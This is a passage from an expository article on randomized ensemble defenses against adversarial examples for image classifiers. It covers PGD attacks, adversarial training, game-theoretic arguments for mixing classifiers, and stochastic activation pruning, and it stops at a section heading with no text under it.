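# Randomized Ensemble Defenses Against Adversarial Examples and Their Results Under Adaptive Attack

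## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and mixed strategies

A randomized ensemble is a set of classifiers from which a system draws one at random, with fixed probabilities, for each input it labels. Researchers have proposed such ensembles as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The idea comes from game theory, where choosing at random often works better against a well-informed opponent than committing to a single move. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, used this reasoning to build a two-classifier defense and reported a large gain in accuracy under attack. Attacks that better accounted for the sampling later removed much of the gain, and Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, list the defense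 as broken. Researchers have since studied when random selection helps and how to measure the benefit reliably.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier takes an image, stored as a vector of numbers $x$, and returns one label from a fixed list. If the true label is $y$, an adversarial example is a nearby input $x+\delta$ that a person would still label $y$ but the classifier would not. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, noted that very small changes to correctly classified images fooled the best image networks of the time with high probability.

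Most studies define "nearby" with an $\ell_p$ norm, allowing the attacker any perturbation $\delta$ in the ball $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. The radius $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of a perturbation is its largest absolute entry, so the attacker may change every number in the image by up to $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the size is ordinary Euclidean length, and the attacker may concentrate the change on a few pixels.

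The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Color values run from 0 to 255 and are usually rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the attacker can shift each value by up to eight of the original steps. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this budget for its public ranking of CIFAR-10 defenses, and Pinot and colleagues write it as 0.031. Researchers pick the budget so that no allowed change should alter the true label. It is a convention that real attackers need not follow, and Croce and colleagues describe resistance to such perturbations as a necessary but not sufficient kind of robustness.

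### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

An attacker who can see inside the network treats the search for $\delta$ as an optimization problem. What the attacker ultimately wants to raise is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. That loss is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives no direction in which to move. Attackers therefore optimize a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which grows as the probability that the network assigns to the true label falls. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeats one step:

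$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $L$ is the surrogate loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any point outside the allowed ball to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, $\Pi$ clips each coordinate. Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from single networks, so it doesn't show what an attacker should optimize when there are several.

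The same paper made PGD the core of adversarial training (AT), which solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In practice the inner maximum is a PGD attack on the network in its current state. The training program perturbs a batch of images in this way, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and goes on to the next batch. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

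AT is still the baseline that other defenses have to beat, and it leaves much room for improvement. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 models reach 27% to 64% accuracy under attack at the 8/255 budget, compared with 82% to 94% on unaltered images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports about 50% accuracy under attack for a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, using a fast form of training. Dbouk and Shanbhag trace the interest in ensembles to a common belief that one network lacks the capacity to withstand every allowed perturbation, and that several diverse networks might compensate for each other's weaknesses.

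### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate

A classifier's robust accuracy is ideally the share of test inputs it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this share exactly is NP-hard for $\ell_p$ balls, even for a single-layer network. Researchers instead run an attack and report the share of inputs on which the attack fails as robust accuracy.

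This figure can be too high but not too low, because an input is certainly vulnerable if an attack finds a perturbation that changes its label, while a better attack might still succeed where this one failed. Suppose that an attack fools a classifier on 450 of 1,000 images, including those it misclassified without any attack. The robust accuracy under that attack is 55%. If another attack fools the same classifier on 150 more of the images, the true figure is at most 40%.

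Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A verifier proves for a given input that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that accuracy under attack is always at least as high as certified accuracy. True robust accuracy lies between the two, but the certified bound is often far too low to show which of two defenses is more robust, so most of the evidence on randomized ensembles consists of attack results.

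*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how misleading such results can be. It retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers using AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. The version of AutoAttack that takes slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. Even the version that takes less computation gave a figure more than 10% lower for 13 models.

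In one experiment, Croce and Hein showed that a classifier can look robust merely because its output scores are very large. The network then assigns the true label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, leaving PGD without a direction to step in. On one published CIFAR-10 model, almost every entry of the gradient was rounded to zero. Dividing all the scores by the same positive constant does not change any predicted label, and after Croce and Hein rescaled the scores in this way, the same attack assessed the model's robustness much more accurately.

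*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) observes that adversarial training (AT) protects a classifier only against the kinds of attack anticipated during training, so a novel attack may still succeed. For this reason, researchers now expect a new defense to be tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed around the details of that defense.

Randomness makes the measurement even harder. Croce and colleagues excluded randomized classifiers from their ranking, partly because random variation in the gradients makes standard attacks much less effective. They also noted that a randomized classifier may label the same input differently between runs, so the definition of robust accuracy has to change. They accepted that randomization can be useful and offered to include randomized classifiers if someone found a reliable standard test.

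### Randomized ensembles and averaged ensembles

Let $f_1,\dots,f_M$ be $M$ classifiers, the members of the ensemble, and let $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M$ be probabilities that add up to 1. The randomized ensemble $f_\alpha$, which many papers call a mixture, works as follows:

$$f_\alpha(x) = f_i(x)\quad\text{with probability } \alpha_i$$

For each input, the system draws a member at random and returns that member's label, so the label is a random variable. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, therefore score a mixture by its expected 0-1 loss, which is the probability of drawing a member that gives the wrong label.

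An averaged ensemble runs every member and combines their outputs. If $s_i(x)_c$ is the score that member $i$ assigns to class $c$, the averaged ensemble returns

$$\bar f(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i(x)_c$$

and it returns the same label every time. Suppose that two of three members classify a picture as a cat, the remaining one classifies it as a dog, and the summed scores favor the cat. The averaged ensemble always answers "cat". A randomized ensemble with equal probabilities answers "dog" in a third of the runs. As Pinot and colleagues put the contrast, a minority disappears when classifiers vote, whereas under sampling each member keeps an influence equal to its probability. The two designs also differ in cost, since averaging runs $M$ networks for each input and sampling runs one. Dbouk and Shanbhag put the extra computation of recent averaged ensembles at four to five times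 that of a single network, and they see the saving as a main attraction of randomized ensembles.

### The game and the order of play

In a zero-sum game, two players choose strategies, and whatever one gains the other loses. A pure strategy is a single move, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over possible moves. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the opponent. Pinot and colleagues model adversarial examples as a zero-sum game in which the defender chooses a classifier, the attacker chooses a perturbation for each input, and the attacker's gain is the defender's error rate. A single classifier is then a pure strategy for the defender, and a randomized ensemble is a mixed one. They argue that for any single classifier, some mixture does better, under assumptions about how the attacker is penalized.

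The value of a mixture depends on what the attacker knows and when. Papers on randomized ensembles generally assume a white-box attacker. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) describes this attacker as one who knows the architecture, the weights and any preprocessing, can compute all gradients, and may query the classifier as often as needed. For a randomized ensemble, the attacker also knows the sampling probabilities. Only the draw is hidden, and the attacker can neither predict nor influence it.

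The adversarial risk of a randomized ensemble is its expected error against the best such attacker:

$$R(f_\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)\ne y\}\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if perturbation $\delta$ fools member $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the probability that a randomly drawn member is fooled. The attacker picks the $\delta$ that maximizes this probability. The outer expectation averages this maximum over inputs and their true labels.

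The maximum is outside the sum over members because the attacker must choose a perturbation before the system draws a member. The defender has already published the members and their probabilities, but the attacker must commit to one perturbation for the input without knowing which member will be drawn. If the maximum were inside the sum, the attacker would see the draw first and could tailor a perturbation to each member. The risk would then be the average of the members' own adversarial risks, $\sum_i \alpha_i R(f_i)$. A single perturbation can never do better on average than tailored ones, so $R(f_\alpha)$ is at most this average, and any improvement over it comes from making the attacker commit before the draw. A practical attack must therefore average over the defender's randomness, an approach known as expectation over transformation (EOT).

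The definition counts errors per prediction, so it does not measure the easier task of an attacker who can submit an input many times and needs only one success.

### A two-classifier example

Matching pennies is the textbook example of a game in which players benefit from mixing, or choosing their moves at random. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict loses every time, but can reduce this to half the time on average by tossing the coin.

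Gnecco Heredia and colleagues applied the game to two classifiers, A and B, that both label an input correctly. Within the budget, a perturbation $\delta_A$ fools A and a perturbation $\delta_B$ fools B, but no perturbation fools both. The entries below give the error in each case.

| Member drawn | Attacker uses $\delta_A$ | Attacker uses $\delta_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

A defender who always uses A fails every time against $\delta_A$, and one who always uses B fails every time against $\delta_B$. If the defender instead draws A with probability $q$ and B with probability $1-q$, then $\delta_A$ succeeds with probability $q$ and $\delta_B$ with probability $1-q$. The attacker knows $q$ and chooses the perturbation more likely to succeed, so the error is $\max(q, 1-q)$. This is smallest at $q = 1/2$, where it equals 1/2, so two classifiers with no robustness on this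 input together answer correctly half the time. Moving second does not help the attacker against the even mixture, because both perturbations succeed equally often. With $M$ members, no two of which share a perturbation, an even mixture reduces the error to $1/M$.

The analysis above assumes that no perturbation fools both classifiers. If the ball also contains a perturbation $\delta_{AB}$ that does, the table gains a column with a 1 in both rows. The attacker can then choose $\delta_{AB}$ and succeed with probability $q\cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot 1 = 1$ for every value of $q$, regardless of which classifier is drawn.

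Both situations can occur in the same data set. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a line. Half of the data is at 0 and belongs to the negative class. The other half belongs to the positive class and is split equally between $-1$ and $+1$. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. Classifier $f_1$ labels a point positive only if it is below $-1/2$, and classifier $f_2$ only if it is above $1/2$. Each has an adversarial risk of 1, because the attacker can push the points at 0 across its boundary and move the positive points to 0, where it labels them negative.

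For an even mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$, the error depends on the class. The adversary can move a point that starts at 0 left to fool $f_1$ or right to fool $f_2$, but not both. As in matching pennies, the expected error on each of these points is 1/2. The adversary moves every positive point to 0, where both classifiers are wrong, so mixing doesn't help there. The total error is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = \tfrac34$.

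Meunier and colleagues also use the example to show what would change if the attacker had to move first. If the attacker were known to push every point at 0 to $+1$, the defender could use $f_1$, which labels $+1$ as negative and so classifies those points correctly. The risk would drop to 1/2. To avoid this, the attacker would have to randomize too, pushing points left or right with equal probability, which would return the risk to 3/4. An attacker who moves second always has a deterministic best response and so doesn't need to randomize.

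For trained networks, the value of mixing therefore depends on how often inputs resemble the points at 0 in this example. Dbouk and Shanbhag expect such inputs to be hard to produce in large numbers, because a perturbation that fools one network tends to fool others.

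## The argument that a random mixture beats any single classifier

In matching pennies, mixing helps because the two classifiers have different weaknesses. Pinot and colleagues make the much broader claim that some mixture beats any single classifier. They prove that no classifier and attack are optimal against each other, then show how to improve on any single classifier by mixing it with another. Both proofs assume that the attacker is penalized for perturbing inputs. Most robustness studies include no such penalty, and without it neither result holds in general.

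### The game and its trivial equilibrium

The formal game has two classes, negative and positive. The defender chooses a classifier $f$ that returns the sign of a continuous function. The attacker chooses a rule $\phi$ that maps each input and its true label to a perturbed input at most $\epsilon$ away. The payoff $R(f,\phi)$ is the resulting error rate. At this stage neither player randomizes. A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair $(f,\phi)$ in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

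If a classifier and an attack form a pure equilibrium, mixing cannot help the defender. Against the equilibrium attack, no classifier makes fewer errors than the equilibrium classifier, so no random choice among classifiers makes fewer on average. The attacker can use that attack against any mixture. An argument that mixing always helps therefore has to rule out pure equilibria.

In the usual setting, where the attacker incurs no penalty for perturbations within the budget $\epsilon$, Pinot and colleagues themselves give an example in which neither the attacker nor a defender using a single classifier can gain by changing strategy. Their data form two bell curves on a line, one for each class. Suppose the classes are equally common and the curves have the same width, with the negative class centered at $-m$ and the positive class at $m$, where $m$ is larger than $\epsilon$. The Bayes classifier,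 which picks the more probable class at each point, has its boundary at 0. The attacker shifts every point in the negative class right by $\epsilon$ and every point in the positive class left by $\epsilon$. The two curves still cross at 0, so the defender has no reason to move the boundary. The attacker cannot do better either, because these shifts already push every point within reach across the boundary.

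Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial and pathological. In it, the attacker moves some points that are too far from the boundary to cross it, and others that the classifier would mislabel even without an attack. It is still an equilibrium of the game most robustness studies use, and in that game no mixture beats the Bayes classifier on these data.

### An attacker who pays for perturbations

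Pinot and colleagues consider the unrestricted attacker unrealistic. In their example of an autonomous car, such an attacker could alter every image that the camera might receive on any trip, at no cost. They therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff:

$$\inf_f\;\sup_\phi\;\big[R(f,\phi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\phi)\big],\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

The perturbation budget still applies. The function $\Omega$ measures how much the attacker changes the data, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Under the mass penalty, $\Omega$ is the share of points that the attacker moves, which Pinot and colleagues relate to a limit on queries. Under the norm penalty, it is the average distance moved. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard search for a small perturbation that changes the label, uses a similar term.

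With the mass penalty, the attacker can decide about each point separately. Moving a correctly labeled point across the boundary gains 1 and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, a net gain of $1-\lambda$, so the attacker moves every such point that lies within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. The attacker does not move correctly labeled points that are too far away to cross, or points the classifier already mislabels, because moving them would incur the penalty without any gain. With the norm penalty, the attacker moves the same points, but only as far as the boundary, because a shorter move incurs a smaller penalty.

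The defender's best response to a given attack is to label each region with the class that is more common there after the attack has moved the data.

These two responses are incompatible, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 under either penalty (Theorem 1 of the paper). The best attack on any classifier moves all the positive points in a thin strip on the positive side of the boundary to the other side. The negative points in the strip stay, because the classifier already mislabels them. The strip now contains only negative points, so the defender would do better to label it negative. The classifier is therefore not a best response to the attack.

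In the trivial equilibrium, the attacker moved positive points from farther away into the strip, which made the positive label worth keeping there. The attacker gained nothing from these moves, so any penalty on moving points, however small, stops them.

The proof also requires the strip to already contain some negative points. Pinot and colleagues ensure this by assuming that both classes have full support, meaning that each class has some probability of producing an example in any region of the input space.

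They conclude that an attack chosen without knowledge of the classifier, such as one meant to transfer to many networks, always does strictly worse than an attack tailored to that classifier. They also conclude that adversarial training never produces a perfect defense, because once the defender has retrained against the best attack, a different attack becomes the best one.

### What the lack of an equilibrium implies for the defender

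It is tempting to conclude that a defender in a game without a pure equilibrium should randomize. That does not follow. Suppose that a defender can choose between three classifiers and an attacker between two attacks, with these error rates:

| Classifier | Attack $\phi_A$ | Attack $\phi_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If the defender uses A or B, the attacker prefers the attack that fools it, and the defender then prefers to switch. If the defender uses C, both attacks work equally well, but the defender would do better with whichever of A and B withstands the chosen attack. Yet C alone guarantees an error rate of 1/2, and no mixture of the three classifiers can guarantee a lower one, because the attacker can choose between $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ by tossing a coin.

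In this game, randomizing helps only the attacker. If the attacker moves first with a single attack, it achieves nothing, because the defender picks the classifier that withstands it. Choosing the attack by coin toss raises the error rate to 1/2. If the defender moves first, the error rate is 1/2 whether or not the defender randomizes.

In the adversarial examples game, the defender moves first, so mixing helps only if the best mixture has a lower risk than the best single classifier. Theorem 1 does not establish whether it does, and Pinot and colleagues address that question with a separate result.

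### Mixing a classifier with the answer to its best attack

Theorem 2 starts from any classifier $f_1$. Let $\phi$ be the best attack on $f_1$, and let $f_2$ be the defender's best response to $\phi$. The mixture draws $f_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $f_2$ with probability $1-\alpha$. Under the mass penalty, for every $\alpha$ satisfying

$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1,$$

the mixture has a strictly lower penalized risk against its own best attack than $f_1$ has against $\phi$.

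As in matching pennies, an attack on one member should fail on the other. Mixing exposes the defender to new attacks aimed at $f_2$, but each attack now works only part of the time. The weights must be chosen so that the drop in each attack's success rate outweighs the harm from the new attacks.

The proof is easiest to follow on a line. Let $f_1$ label points to the right of 0 positive and all others negative. The proof uses an $f_2$ that differs from $f_1$ only in the strip between 0 and $\epsilon$, which it labels negative. The attacker's payoff can change for four groups of points. The table gives the payoff per point after the penalty, first in general and then for $\alpha=0.9$, with a penalty of 0.2 and with no penalty.

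| Points | $f_1$ alone | Mixture | $\lambda=0.2$ | $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, between 0 and $\epsilon$ | $1-\lambda$ | $\max(1-\alpha,\,1-\lambda)$ | 0.8 → 0.8 | 1 → 1 |
| Positive, between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$ | 0 | $\max(0,\,1-\alpha-\lambda)$ | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.1 |
| Negative, between 0 and $\epsilon$ | 1 | $\max(\alpha,\,1-\lambda)$ | 1 → 0.9 | 1 → 1 |
| Negative, between $-\epsilon$ and 0 | $1-\lambda$ | $\max(0,\,\alpha-\lambda)$ | 0.8 → 0.7 | 1 → 0.9 |

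The positive points between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$ show the effect of the attacker's penalty. They were safe under $f_1$ alone, but against the mixture the attacker can push them into the strip, where $f_2$ mislabels them. With a penalty of 0.2, the attacker would incur 0.2 for a 10% chance of success, so it is better to leave them alone. The condition $\alpha>1-\lambda$ ensures that the penalty exceeds the expected gain, so the defender gets the benefit of $f_2$ without suffering from its weakness. The condition $\alpha>\lambda$ ensures that the defender's loss does not increase on the positive points in the strip, which $f_2$ mislabels even without an attack.

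The theorem gives no size for the improvement, but the terms of its proof do. Within the stated range of $\alpha$, the penalized risk falls by

$$(1-\alpha)\,p$$

where $p$ is the probability that a data point is negative and lies within $\epsilon$ of the boundary, on either side. Since $1-\alpha$ must be smaller than $\lambda$, the guaranteed gain is always less than $\lambda p$. If such points make up 10% of the data and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the gain is less than one percentage point. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the allowed range for $\alpha$ shrinks toward nothing, and so does the gain. At $\lambda=0.01$, for example, the defender would have to use $f_1$ more than 99% of the time.

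The norm-penalty version has the same limitation. Its relabeled strip stops some distance $d$ short of the points that were safe under $f_1$, so any new attack must move a point at least that far. The weight on $f_2$ must then be less than $\lambda d$, where $d$ is smaller than the budget $\epsilon$, so the range of allowed weights shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ goes to 0.

### The toy example: 8, 7 and 6.5 successful attacks

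Pinot and colleagues illustrate the advantage of mixing with a drawing of points from two classes on either side of a straight boundary. Eight attacks succeed against the Bayes classifier. Adversarial training changes the label of a zone near the boundary to protect one class. This prevents 5 of the attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, so the total falls to $8-5+4=7$.

The mixture uses the Bayes classifier half the time. The rest of the time it uses a second classifier that gives the opposite label in a strip along the boundary. Two of the original attacks still always succeed. The other six now succeed half the time, and three new attacks also succeed half the time:

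$$2+6\cdot\tfrac12+3\cdot\tfrac12=6.5$$

The example is not an instance of Theorem 2. A weight of 1/2 is outside the theorem's range for every $\lambda$, because the larger of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ is never below 1/2. The count also includes no penalty for the attacker. The mixture does better here because the points are arranged so that it weakens six attacks and creates only three. If the strip had created more than six new attacks, the mixture would have done worse than the Bayes classifier.

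The example also doesn't show that the defender needs a mixture. If the defender uses the Bayes classifier with probability $\alpha$, the number of successful attacks, counted the same way, is $2+6\alpha+3(1-\alpha)=5+3\alpha$. This is lowest at $\alpha=0$, when the defender always uses the second classifier and only 5 attacks succeed, because the strip is as wide as the budget and the six points cannot get past it. The mixture does better than the Bayes classifier because it sometimes uses a more robust one, and the attacker's uncertainty about the draw does not reduce the number of successful attacks.

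### Mixing when perturbations are free

When $\lambda$ is 0, the same thing happens in the proof's construction on the line. For each point, a single perturbation fools every member that any perturbation can fool. Having to choose the perturbation before a member is drawn therefore does not weaken the attack, and the mixture's risk is the weighted average of the members' risks. This average is lower than the risk of $f_1$ only if $f_2$ is more robust than $f_1$, and in that case $f_2$ alone has an even lower risk.

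An exact best response to the attack on $f_1$ would relabel the strips on both sides of the boundary, as Pinot and colleagues acknowledge in a note to the toy example. That does create a version of matching pennies. If $f_1$ correctly labels a point within $\epsilon$ of the boundary, the attacker can either move it across, where only $f_2$ is right, or leave it in place, where only $f_1$ is right. With $\alpha$ at least 1/2, the error on such a point falls from 1 to $\alpha$.

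The cost comes from the points between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$ from the boundary. They were safe under $f_1$, but the attacker can now move them into a strip where $f_2$ is wrong, which raises their error from 0 to $1-\alpha$. Let $p_{\text{near}}$ be the share of the data that $f_1$ labels correctly within $\epsilon$ of the boundary, and $p_{\text{far}}$ the share between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$. The overall gain is

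$$(1-\alpha)\,(p_{\text{near}}-p_{\text{far}})$$

and it is positive only if the data are denser close to the boundary. A good classifier tends to have the opposite pattern, since it puts its boundary where data are sparse. For the two bell curves with centers more than $2\epsilon$ from the boundary, $p_{\text{far}}$ is larger and mixing raises the risk. Dbouk and Shanbhag derive a bound that keeps a randomized ensemble from doing worse than its worst member, but it can still do worse than $f_1$.

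The bell curves are not an isolated case, because Pydi and Jog (2022) proved in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the unpenalized two-class game in ordinary Euclidean space has a pure Nash equilibrium. In their game, the defender may use any decision region, however irregular, and the attacker may redistribute the data in any way within the budget, including by sending identical inputs to different places. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) concludes from results of this kind that choosing first gives neither player an advantage. Theorem 1 and its consequence for transferable attacks therefore depend on the penalty.

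A small penalty cannot restore much of the mixture's advantage. The attacker can move at most all of the data, so the mass penalty lowers any classifier's risk by at most $\lambda$. If a single classifier is optimal without the penalty, no mixture can beat it by more than $\lambda$ with it. Theorem 1 holds at both $\lambda=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.5$, but at $\lambda=0.001$ a mixture can beat that classifier by at most 0.1 percentage points.

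A defender who cannot use arbitrary decision regions may still need a mixture. In Meunier and colleagues' one-dimensional example, mixing the two available classifiers lowered the risk to 3/4. A classifier that labels every input negative would have a risk of only 1/2, but it was not one of the two. Whether a mixture beats every single classifier therefore depends on which ones are available.

### The remaining premises

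Theorem 2 allows only deterministic attacks, which always move a given point to the same place. Pinot and colleagues justify this by noting that they knew of no efficient randomized attack. The restriction is harmless because an attacker who moves second does not need to randomize. Meunier and colleagues prove this for the game without a penalty, and the same reasoning applies with one because the penalty is also added up point by point.

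Theorem 2 compares the mixture with the classifier $f_1$ that went into it. For any single classifier there is a better mixture, but the theorem does not identify one mixture that is better than all single classifiers. If some single classifier achieves the lowest penalized risk among single classifiers, the mixture built from it beats them all. Otherwise, another single classifier might improve on $f_1$ as much as the mixture does. In practice, a developer with the computing power to train two networks could instead train one larger network, and the theorem does not show which would be more robust.

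The theorem also requires the classifier $f_2$ to be optimal against the optimal attack on $f_1$. In the proof, $f_2$ agrees with $f_1$ everywhere outside a precisely placed strip. A trained network does not have this structure. It may repeat $f_1$'s mistakes on attacked inputs, which removes the benefit. It may also differ from $f_1$ in regions unrelated to the attack, giving the attacker new targets.

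BAT, the defense that Pinot and colleagues built on the theorem, gives the adversarially trained network a weight of 0.8. The mass-penalty version of the theorem applies to that weight only when $\lambda$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, but the PGD attack used to test BAT has no penalty.

Full support is also a strong assumption for images. If the budget is small enough that no allowed change alters the true label, no image can be within $\epsilon$ of both a cat and a dog, since it would need both labels. The classes are therefore more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Meunier and colleagues show that in this case a deterministic classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class has zero adversarial risk, so no mixture can do better. Any benefit from mixing on such data must come from the limits of the classifiers that people can train in practice.

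### Letting both sides randomize

Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both players may randomize. Meunier and colleagues took up that question and dropped the penalty. In their version, the defender chooses a probability distribution over classifiers, and the attacker may move each point at random within the budget. They compare three quantities:

- $V_{\text{det}}$, the lowest adversarial risk of any single classifier available to the defender
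- $V_{\text{rand}}$, the lowest adversarial risk of any randomized classifier
- $D$, the highest risk that an attacker can guarantee by choosing a randomized attack before seeing the classifier

A defender who may randomize can always choose not to, so $V_{\text{rand}}$ is at most $V_{\text{det}}$. An attacker who moves first cannot do better than one who moves second, so $D$ is at most $V_{\text{rand}}$. The main theorem of Meunier and colleagues is that these last two are equal:

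$$D=V_{\text{rand}}\le V_{\text{det}}$$

In optimization terms, the game has no duality gap. The result holds for the 0-1 loss with ordinary neural networks and does not require a particular data distribution. In the example on the line, with only two classifiers to choose from, $D$ and $V_{\text{rand}}$ are both 3/4 and $V_{\text{det}}$ is 1.

This establishes that randomized classifiers are the right set of strategies to search for a stable solution. A defender can use a randomized classifier to get as close as desired to a risk of $D$, and an attacker who commits to the right randomized attack can force any defender's risk to be at least $D$. In general, these two strategies form only an approximate equilibrium, because a best randomized classifier may not exist. When the defender has a finite set of classifiers to choose from, an exact equilibrium exists.

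The benefit of mixing is the difference between $V_{\text{rand}}$ and $V_{\text{det}}$, and the theorem does not show that this difference is nonzero. All three quantities are zero when the classes are well separated and the choice of classifier is unrestricted. Meunier and colleagues say that the conditions under which a defender needs randomization are still unknown.

The theorem also gives no way to find a good mixture or to check one. For a fixed set of $L$ classifiers, Meunier and colleagues propose an algorithm that repeatedly attacks the current mixture and shifts probability away from the members that do badly. After $T$ rounds, the best weights found have a risk within

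$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the optimum on the training data, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\delta$ is the error in estimating each member's loss under the best attack. More rounds reduce the second term but not the first. Making $\delta$ small is the hard part. Even if all the members are linear, finding the best perturbation against an evenly weighted mixture is NP-hard, because it amounts to finding the direction that puts as many of them as possible on the wrong side.

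Meunier and colleagues mixed ten randomly generated linear classifiers and tested them on synthetic data. The negative class was centered at the origin, and the positive class was split between two clusters centered 3 units away on opposite sides. The best mixture was strictly better than the best single classifier only when the attack budget exceeded 2, or two-thirds of the distance from the negative center to either positive center. The setting also favors mixing, because no single line can separate the negative class from positive clusters on both sides of it.

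Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks on the current mixture. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over one percentage point at the 8/255 budget. Training took about four times as long as standard adversarial training with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Meunier and colleagues caution that the computing time the experiments require makes precise conclusions difficult.

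A further test with five networks shows how much the choice of attack matters, even when the gain is small. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the mixture was most robust at the end of training, after 198 passes through the data. Under a stronger 100-step attack, its robust accuracy at that point was 45.3%, lower than the 47.6% it had after 101 passes.

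## Stochastic pruning, boosted adversarial training and the robustness they reported

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed a randomized defense on game-theoretic grounds in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, two years before Pinot and colleagues published their theorems. Their method makes random changes inside a single network, while BAT draws one of two separately trained networks, and Meunier and colleagues trained up to five networks together. All three groups reported higher accuracy under attack than a deterministic baseline, by about one to 45 percentage points.

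### Pruning a network at random

Dhillon and colleagues start from a zero-sum game in which the defender alters the network at random and the attacker perturbs the input:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi,\;\delta\sim\rho}\big[L(f_p,\,x+\delta,\,y)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the defender's probability distribution over altered networks $f_p$, and $\rho$ is the attacker's distribution over perturbations. They state that the best strategies in this game are in general mixed, and they offer Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP) as a mixed strategy. This argument supports randomizing but doesn't favor pruning over other ways to do it, so the evidence for SAP has to come from experiments.

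Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. SAP keeps a random selection of them and sets the rest to zero. For a layer with activations $h_1,\dots,h_a$, it first gives each one a probability in proportion to its size:

$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_{k=1}^{a}|h_k|}$$

It then draws $r$ times from these probabilities, with replacement, and keeps every activation that comes up at least once. Finally, it divides each survivor by its chance of surviving:

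$$h_j \;\to\; \frac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^{r}}$$

Suppose a layer has activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, and $r = 4$. The largest has a 0.4 chance of being picked on each draw, so it survives with probability $1-0.6^4\approx 0.87$, and when it does, SAP scales it up from 4 to about 4.6. The smallest survives only 34% of the time, but is then scaled up from 1 to 2.9. Averaged over many runs, each activation keeps its original value. This is why SAP can be added to a trained network without retraining, whereas ordinary dropout, which removes activations regardless of size, harms accuracy more.

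Once the random draws are fixed, the pruned network is a deterministic classifier. SAP is therefore a randomized ensemble with an enormous number of members that share weights. Pinot and colleagues similarly describe noise injection in general as an infinite mixture of perturbed classifiers.

When the number of draws $r$ is large, almost every activation survives and SAP behaves like the original network, but when $r$ is small, accuracy on unaltered images falls. Dhillon and colleagues got the best results with about as many draws as there are activations in the layer.

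### The results for stochastic pruning

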